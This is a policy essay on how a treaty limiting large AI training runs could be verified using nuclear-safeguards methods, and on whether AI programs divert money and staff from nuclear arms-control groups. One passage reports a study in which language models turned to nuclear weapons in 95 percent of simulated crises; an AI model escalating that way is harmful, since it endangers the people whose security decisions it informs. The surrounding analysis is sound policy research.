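According to Baker, the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements have had no known major failure. That is encouraging, though a violation nobody noticed wouldn't appear in the record. Weaker systems did fail. Before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite IAEA inspections.

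Safeguards also depend on access. By June 2026 the IAEA had been shut out of Iran's bombed nuclear sites for almost a year, and it told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there (IAEA, 2026). It had warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026).

### The same steps for a limit on AI training

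A treaty might require approval for any training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold California's SB-53 uses to define a frontier model. Each step in nuclear safeguards would have a rough counterpart in verifying such a treaty.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Limit on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Amounts and locations of nuclear material | Numbers and locations of AI chips, and planned training runs |
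| Accounting | Stocks against receipts and shipments | Chips against factory and sales records; work done against work declared |
| Seals and cameras | Sealed containers, filmed storerooms | Tamper-evident enclosures, cameras, power and network sensors |
| Inspection | Counting, weighing, sampling, some visits at short notice | Random checks of racks, repeating part of a declared run |
| Quantity and time | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235, with a deadline for each kind of material | 10^26 operations, before the run ends |

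For AI, the accounting step has to track both where chips are and what they are used for. Inspectors can learn a good deal from knowing that a can of plutonium hasn't moved, but a chip can be used for forbidden work without leaving its rack. The nearest nuclear parallel is what the IAEA calls misuse, such as secretly making plutonium in a declared reactor.

The number of chips follows from the limit. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, might sustain about 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second in training, roughly a third of its peak speed. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run takes

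10^26 / (3.5 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 3.3 million chip-days

The limit equals about 33,000 chips running for 100 days. About 9,000 chips could reach it in a year, so a treaty would have to make states declare every site of at least that size. A site with a million chips could reach it in just over three days. Monthly visits might catch the 100-day run, but the largest sites would need continuous monitoring.

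Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. At that rate, a site with 33,000 chips would need about 33 megawatts, which would make it hard to miss. An inspectorate could also count chips as they leave a handful of factories, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips and only three firms make the special memory they need.

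Once a state has declared its chips, checking the count takes little work. Suppose a state declares a million chips, but 33,000 of them, or 3.3 percent, are missing. An inspector who looks for 90 of the declared chips, chosen at random, has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.967^90 ≈ 0.95.

The chips already sold are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The rest belong to small companies and unknown owners. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary work, but 4.5 million is more than 130 times the 33,000 needed for the run, so a treaty would have to begin with a large search through old sales records.

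### What inspectors can't count

If someone steals 8 kilograms of plutonium, the store comes up 8 kilograms short. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Counting chips can help stop a state from training a forbidden model, but it can't show how many copies exist once training is over. Inspectors therefore have much more reason to catch a training run before it ends.

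Better algorithms are also a problem because they reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If they cut it by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 33,000 chips for 100 days would take about 3,700 after two years, well below the size that satellites reliably find. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink like this. A treaty could provide for reviews of monitored chips to look for new training methods, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that such reviews can't rule out progress in secret data centers.

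A model's abilities are even harder to inspect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming through the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this example and argues that there is no equally objective way to measure the harm an AI system might do. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to build one, but judging an AI system's abilities requires someone about as capable as its makers.

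A limit on operations avoids that problem by using size as a stand-in for danger. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart chose it for that reason in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They would prefer a rule based on evidence that a particular system is safe, but think the science isn't ready. A limit on size will stop some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

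### From nuclear lessons to technical proposals

Baker's 2023 study is now mainly useful as history. He wrote it at Stanford University, relying mainly on a nonproliferation textbook and treaty texts. He concluded that states could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty to ones they had managed in nuclear arms control, if they prepared by finding an affordable way to inspect chips without exposing secrets and by starting with a limited system that they could tighten later.

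The second idea has good support. Safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before the long-range ones, which mattered more to them. The first idea was a research program that nobody had carried out.

Two years later, Baker was at RAND and wrote a longer paper with two RAND colleagues, a researcher at the University of Bristol, and Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and covers AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. RAND issued it as a working paper before formal peer review.

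They divide the problem much as safeguards do. Inspectors must check that the work a state declares is what it claims to be, and that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centers or in hidden ones. The paper proposes six largely separate ways of checking, which it calls layers:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a chip's power use
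- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer should in principle be able to catch a violation by itself. The last three need little new technology, and nuclear inspectors and intelligence agencies already use versions of them. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The first three could provide much more conclusive evidence, but Baker and colleagues say a state could probably get around them until researchers solve several problems.

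One problem is deciding whether a chip contains only what its published design shows. Another is working out from the traffic between chips whether a data center ran only the declared job. Inspectors also need to know how much work the chips should have done, to compare with what the operator reports.

This last problem resembles the one at the big plutonium plant. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so a forbidden run of 3.3 million chip-days would be 9 percent of its capacity. At a site with a million chips, the same run would be less than 1 percent, too small to find if inspectors could estimate the site's work only to within a few percent. The IAEA couldn't solve the plutonium problem with better scales alone and also needed seals, cameras and visits, which is a good argument for combining several layers of verification.

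*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) found, in a test on a single chip, that a sensor clamped to the outside of the power supply could check whether the chip was doing the work its operator had declared.

Both sides must also trust the equipment, a problem nuclear inspectors have long dealt with. Under START, a 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow, the host escorted the inspectors and supplied some of their instruments, which the inspectors could test against known samples. AI companies would also worry about protecting their models and data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The paper suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for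 tampering with remote monitors.

### Where the proposals are weakest

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Six include satellite surveillance, and six would allow inspections of suspicious sites. The nuclear influence on these measures is plain, though any inspectorate would probably arrive at some of them independently.

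They sort the measures in the proposals by purpose. Fifteen are for checking that monitored sites comply, 11 are for controlling the supply of new chips, and only eight are for finding hidden sites. They think the first two tasks are technically feasible and would remain so even if dangerous models came to need far fewer chips. Finding hidden sites would fail first, because a small data center looks like any other building. Their analysis leaves out law, cost and politics, so it probably makes the first two tasks look easier than they are.

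The 2025 report by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is one of the eight. By this count, it includes nine of the 15 measures for monitored sites, three of the 11 for supply, and five of the eight for finding hidden sites. The RAND paper includes seven, three and five, respectively. Both cover hidden sites fairly well but leave out most of the export controls and production limits that would stop new chips from reaching them. This is partly because both explain how to check an agreement and leave open what it should restrict.

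*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a smaller start, with monitoring devices only in the data centers that train the most powerful models. Inspectors could then confirm what those sites had done, but would learn nothing about the others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a much stricter draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors couldn't be sure they were doing only permitted work. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off. Switching chips off comes closest to sealing a container and avoids most of the unsolved technical problems, but it would be extremely expensive because the same chips run services that millions of people use.

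Time is a problem for all of these plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is improving much faster than nuclear technology did. None of the proposals addresses Ian Stewart's earlier objection that states won't create an inspectorate before they agree on the danger.

### A review of the nuclear comparison

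In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz systematically reviewed this kind of writing. She searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the web for English-language work, using terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence", and followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear experience, and excluded those that made no recommendations for AI or barely engaged with a nuclear case. That left 43 works in four groups, covering the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

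Hatz cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model for AI, and most analyses stress the limits of the comparison. Some of the difficulties, such as the leading role of private companies, also came up at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable. Others are that chips, unlike uranium, aren't radioactive, and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Hatz presents Baker's study as the main counterpoint to the skeptics.

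She concludes that the comparison is valuable even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, provides warnings from past failures such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and makes bold ideas easier to discuss. Her conclusion is reasonable, but her selection of sources favors it. A short article dismissing the comparison would probably have fallen outside the 43, so the review is better evidence of how people use nuclear history than of how many experts find it useful. She also left out work on extending existing law to particular military uses of AI, a subject closer to what most nuclear organizations do.

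### Who does this work

Hatz is the only author here with a post at a nuclear institution, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Center for Nuclear Disarmament. She also belongs to the university's department of peace and conflict research. The others are at RAND, AI policy groups and universities. Kimpson, for example, works in a mathematics department in Melbourne and is affiliated with MATS, an AI safety program. Title pages list only current employers, so one of the authors could be a former inspector, but none of the papers identifies one. Like most of the others, Baker learned about safeguards from books and treaties.

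Some people with a background in nuclear verification or weapons laboratories have taken up AI, but they have mostly worked on AI in nuclear forces rather than on verifying AI agreements.

| Person | Nuclear background | Employer for AI work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | Monitored the Yongbyon site in North Korea | Federation of American Scientists | Future of Life Institute |
| Alice Saltini | Worked for the body preparing to verify the test ban | European Leadership Network, then the Center for Nonproliferation Studies | European Union, for her 2025 brief |
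| Dimitri Kusnezov | Chief scientist, National Nuclear Security Administration | NTI | Hess Foundation and individual donors, for FutureSafe's 2025 report |
| Daniel Kroth | Held a post at Lawrence Livermore | Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | Carnegie Corporation of New York, for Firebreaks |

Wolfsthal came closest to checking limits on AI itself, because the project he started later discussed whether AI could have its own IAEA.

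Lack of funding is one likely reason that so few nuclear verification specialists have moved into this work. No grant in Carnegie's lists of October 2025 and January 2026 has verifying AI agreements as its stated purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as funders for the technical work. Safeguards specialists wouldn't normally know these funders, except for some of the philanthropists.

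The work also calls for different skills. Baker and colleagues list 11 selected research and infrastructure problems for the three technical layers. Most concern chip design, software or machine learning. Only three are close to what safeguards engineers do: building suitable sensors, making tamper-proof enclosures, and setting up small computer clusters that two parties who distrust each other can both secure.

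Nuclear specialists might be more useful in deciding what to do with the results. A sensor on a power supply can raise an alarm, but someone has to decide whether the alarm justifies a visit, how to ask for one, and what to conclude if the state refuses. The IAEA's staff have been dealing with those decisions in Iran.

An AI group may find such recruits most easily at the Accelerator, which has seven participants from the Energy Department and its sites.

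## Whether AI work weakens the nuclear mission

If an AI group recruited a safeguards engineer, a nuclear employer would lose one at a bad time. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limit on their strategic forces. Ploughshares' *The New START treaty expired* (2026) noted reports that the two governments might keep to the limits for six more months. Five days after the treaty expired, the Federation of American Scientists held its Washington roundtable on AI and nuclear risks. People in the field disagree about whether such meetings distract from nuclear work or are part of it.

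### The complaint about money and attention

Gross makes the complaint most directly in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*. Gross, who belongs to a young leaders program at the Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, writes that governments and foundations are moving money to pandemics, AI and climate change, which leaves fewer careers in nuclear policy. The end of New START makes this worse, because treaty inspections gave inspectors, analysts and diplomats skills that are hard to acquire any other way.

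Gross doesn't name an organization that lost nuclear staff to AI, or say how much of the missing money went to AI. MacArthur, the biggest donor to leave the nuclear field, didn't leave for AI. Krepon complained in 2021 that "fashions change in grant making", but by his account the foundation's next big bet was on homelessness. Nuclear grants also fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, before most of the larger AI programs opened.

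In Ploughshares' *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025), Emma Belcher calls total funding for the field "dangerously low relative to the risks". She doesn't blame AI, but with so little money in the field, diverting even a small amount to AI would hurt.

### The defense

James McKeon of Carnegie Corporation of New York told Axios that nuclear threats are "still with us" and that emerging technologies are complicating them. He had apparently worked on those threats at NTI, whose 2021 staff list includes a James McKeon in its nuclear policy program. Kimball treats AI and nuclear weapons as one agenda. In his September 2026 editorial, he asks nuclear-armed states to report on their use of AI and to negotiate new caps on their arsenals.

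This defense works well for AI in nuclear forces, but less well for the Federation's roundtable on artificial general intelligence or the Bulletin's article on visa fees, which have to be justified on their own merits.

Another defense of the AI work is that nuclear groups wouldn't otherwise have received the money for it. This is probably true of the Future of Life Institute's grants, but less clearly true of Carnegie's, which came from a nuclear budget.

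Gross objects to the loss of nuclear jobs, but not to nuclear specialists taking up AI. He wants them to work with AI safety researchers, climate scientists and health experts, and he sees a precedent in the arms control scholars who rebranded themselves as nonproliferation experts after the Cold War. Those scholars, he writes, kept their funding through the 1990s and 2000s while the wider field shrank.

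Gross's precedent shows that scholars can save their careers by changing subject, but not that the nuclear mission survives the change. The scholars of the 1990s still worked on nuclear weapons and only shifted some of their attention from the superpowers' arsenals to new owners. An analyst who follows funding into AI-aided biology moves much further from the original subject. Gross also doesn't count the scholars who rebranded and lost their funding anyway.

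### NTI before and after

NTI is the best place to test the complaint because it has published its spending by program. The table compares NTI's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) with its report for 2025, *Meeting the Moment* (2026). The first row combines NTI's nuclear programs, of which there were three in 2021 and two in 2025.

| Spending | 2021 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programs | $6.09 million | $6.84 million | +12% |
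| Science and technology (2021), FutureSafe (2025) | $0.79 million | $0.85 million | +8% |
| Biosecurity | $5.99 million | $4.85 million | −19% |
| Communications and public education | $3.11 million | $4.13 million | +33% |
| Management and fundraising | $4.70 million | $5.70 million | +21% |
| Government relations and other programs | $0.94 million | $0.82 million | −13% |
| Total | $21.62 million | $23.19 million | +7% |

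NTI's nuclear spending rose in dollars, and its share of the total rose from 28 to 29 percent. But American consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth over the same four years, so by 2025 nuclear spending had fallen about 6 percent after inflation, and NTI's total spending had fallen about 10 percent.

A critic could fairly object to the first row because in 2021 the science and technology program worked mostly on nuclear subjects, such as cyberattacks on weapons systems and talks with Russian experts about them. If that program counts as nuclear and FutureSafe doesn't, nuclear spending stayed at about $6.9 million, a drop of roughly a sixth after inflation. This is the harshest reasonable reading, because FutureSafe's first report was about nuclear security.

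Even on that reading, little of the money went to AI. FutureSafe cost only $64,000 more than the program it appears to have replaced, while spending on public communications grew by about $1 million. If anything crowded out nuclear analysis at NTI, it was more likely communications.

The number of senior nuclear staff at NTI fell between 2021 and 2024. ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* reproduces NTI's tax filings, which name its officers and best-paid staff. Six of the people listed for 2021 had posts in a nuclear program, compared with four in each of the next two years and three in 2024. Biosecurity had three in both 2021 and 2024. But FutureSafe began in 2025, so it can't have caused the nuclear decline, and senior nuclear staff often leave for government. The filings omit junior staff, and NTI's 2025 report has no staff list, so the 13 people on the nuclear programs' staff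 list at the end of 2021 can't be compared with a later count.

The kind of nuclear work NTI did also changed. In 2021 NTI held six regional workshops to prepare more than 50 countries for the review of a treaty on protecting nuclear material. NTI's *2022 Annual Report* describes a partnership with the State Department and more than 25 countries on verifying the dismantling of warheads, and technical talks with Russian and Chinese experts. The 2025 report mentions neither the partnership nor talks with Russians. It describes a bipartisan task force on proliferation, a tool for comparing 35 reactor designs, the campaign against nuclear testing in Nevada, and workshops with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese participants on fail-safe reviews.

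That is a lot of nuclear work, but less of it than before is about verification and the security of nuclear material. The war in Ukraine and the cuts at the State Department could explain much of the shift. Annual reports are also written partly for donors, so a project missing from one may still be running.

A larger weakness of comparing 2021 with 2025 is that it would miss any drop in nuclear spending that came just as FutureSafe opened. NTI spent $26.1 million in 2024, the last year before FutureSafe, and 11 percent less in 2025. The tax filings don't divide the 2024 total by program, so nuclear spending could have peaked that year and then fallen.

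The filings also cast doubt on the idea that AI drove NTI's donors away. Contributions averaged $36.7 million a year from 2017 to 2019 and $14.7 million from 2020 to 2024. The early figures probably include multiyear pledges, but even so, giving fell well before NTI had a separate AI program.

### A smaller group and a nuclear funder

The Arms Control Association (ACA) is a harder test than NTI because it has ten employees and hired no AI specialist. Xiaodon Liang, who coordinates Firebreaks, wrote a brief on Trump's "Golden Dome" missile defense plan in March 2025, six months before Carnegie approved the grant. The time he now spends on AI leaves him less for subjects like missile defense. If Firebreaks took half his time, it would use an eighth of the combined time of ACA's four policy specialists.

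The Arms Control Association continued its nuclear campaigning. It says that in spring 2025 it encouraged resolutions in both houses of Congress on nuclear talks with Russia and China, and organized a statement on disarmament for a Nonproliferation Treaty meeting. The following winter, with Firebreaks under way, the Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* reported an appeal, signed by former senior officials among others, for Washington and Moscow to respect New START's limits. The Association didn't drop its main subject, but these examples don't show what it would have published if Liang had worked only on nuclear issues.

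Ploughshares is a useful comparison because it has kept its focus on nuclear weapons, although it mainly gives grants and does little research of its own. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2024) reports that it made its largest investment in grants since 2015, even though its own investments lost money. Since 2024 it has broadened its work by opening a Story Center, which published forty pieces in 2025, and launching a network of women leaders that considers nuclear threats together with climate, public health, human rights and new technology. Ploughshares and NTI have also worked together on new ways of talking to the public about nuclear danger.

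An organization can therefore move away from traditional arms control even if it has no AI program. There is also little sign that AI displaced nuclear output at the Federation or the Bulletin. The Federation's nuclear team published its estimate of Russian forces in 2026 as usual, and nuclear weapons took up a larger share of the Bulletin's Doomsday Clock statement that year, while AI's share stayed the same.

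### What an AI grant can pay for

Most of the AI money came as project grants, which an organization can't legally spend on something else. The same rule keeps nuclear project grants from being spent on AI. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* page lists $500,000 in 2013 and again in 2015 for NTI's index of nuclear materials security and a related forum. Such grants can be narrow. One in Ploughshares' *Our Grantees* pays for Arms Control Association staff to help lead a roundtable against the nuclear arms race.

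A project grant can still help the rest of the organization, because it usually includes money for shared costs such as rent, accounting and the director's salary. In 2025, for example, NTI spent $4.09 million on management and $17.49 million on everything else except fundraising, or about 23 cents on management for each dollar of that other spending.

At that rate, FutureSafe's proportional share of management costs was about $199,000. NTI doesn't publish how much its donors allow for shared costs, but an added 10 percent would have been $85,000. If NTI would have had the same office and accountants without FutureSafe, that $85,000 would have covered costs the nuclear programs would otherwise have paid. If management costs grow with each new program, FutureSafe would have fallen $114,000 short, and other funds would have had to cover the difference.

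That money would come from core funding, the kind of support nuclear work has lost most of, because MacArthur had provided so much of it. Whether AI grants cover their full costs therefore matters more than their size in judging whether they harm nuclear work.

Salaries work in a similar way. Suppose an analyst costs $120,000 a year and nuclear grants cover only $70,000. If an AI grant pays the other $50,000, the organization keeps the analyst and gets about seven months of nuclear work a year. Without the AI grant, it may have to let the analyst go and lose all of that work. But if core funding could have covered the $50,000, the AI grant reduced the analyst's nuclear work by five months a year. The staff list and accounts look the same in both cases, so public records can't settle the argument.

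### The opposite complaint

Some critics think nuclear groups wrongly reduce AI to the one danger they know. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, says researchers and grant-makers are fixated on machines launching nuclear weapons. It opens with a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The commentary says scores of similar projects have received millions of dollars from funders including the Pentagon, Carnegie, the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic.

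It argues that no government will let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because nobody has data from a nuclear war to train a model on, enemies could manipulate the model's inputs, and leaders don't give away their most important power. Of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions.

The commentary worries more about three other effects of AI:

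- **Arms races.** Germany had 59 percent as many new battleships as Britain before the First World War and still stayed in the race, and China deters the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads. Leaders may believe that being that far behind in AI would mean losing everything.
- **Misjudgment.** Outsiders can count ships and missiles, but they can't easily tell how good a rival's AI is.
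- **Speed.** AI-enabled hypersonic weapons, which can maneuver around sensors, might cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the nuclear groups, because most of their own AI work isn't about a computer launching missiles. NTI's FutureSafe report warns about corrupted information reaching a president, and SIPRI has studied arms races and speed since at least 2020. The commentary also overstates AI's role in the Doomsday Clock's latest move, which the Bulletin's former editor attributed mainly to nuclear risk. The commentary's point about speed is weaker for a country with infrared satellites, which can detect the launch even if radar picks up the weapon late.

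The commentary makes a stronger case about remedies. It recommends better defenses, AI education for leaders, and limits on hypersonic missiles. The missile limits are ordinary arms control, and a missile expert could work on them without learning how language models fail. If the commentary is right, nuclear groups can do more about AI's effect on war by returning to their traditional work than by opening AI programs.

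A related objection is that nuclear groups bring little technical depth to other kinds of AI risk and mostly attach new names to familiar ideas. The vocabulary is unsettled, and two organizations use "firebreaks" to mean different things. The strongest reply is that the organizations going furthest beyond nuclear weapons often brought in other people for that work, as the Carnegie Endowment did with Holden Karnofsky and NTI did with its biosecurity staff. In those cases, however, the nuclear organization mainly contributes its reputation and audience. The European Leadership Network's Jones thinks nuclear experts have more to offer, especially their experience of talks between rivals. That claim is strongest when the problem is a race between states.

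### Merging and closing

Some organizations could merge or close instead of adding AI work. Toma suggested merging or closing when MacArthur was leaving. She had closed an organization herself, which she said was unusual among nonprofits.

Merging groups saves on management. At NTI's rate, two groups with the Arms Control Association's $1.6 million budget would each spend about $280,000 a year on management. If a merger saved half of one group's management spending, it would free about $140,000 a year for nuclear work. That is more than a third of what the Firebreaks grant would bring the Association in a year, and it would not require anyone to study a new subject.

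Mergers between nonprofits are hard because one director loses a job and legislators hear from one organization instead of two. Kimball describes a similar loss in government. In 1997 Republicans in Congress forced the White House to shrink the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and fold it into the State Department. Kimball credits the agency with helping to achieve the 1963 test ban and the Nonproliferation Treaty, and counts the merger as part of a long loss of expertise. Congress imposed that cut on a government agency, so it is only a rough guide to a merger that two nonprofits choose.

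There are few such mergers to learn from. Toma wrote that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, would soon merge, but it is unclear whether the merger kept donors or staff that the groups would otherwise have lost.

In 2022, NTI was instead setting up a separate body for some of its biosecurity work. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science had its own director, and its responsibilities included screening orders for synthetic DNA. This may explain part of the later fall in NTI's biosecurity spending. A nuclear organization could do the same with AI work that outgrows it, if the new body can pay for its own accountants and rent.
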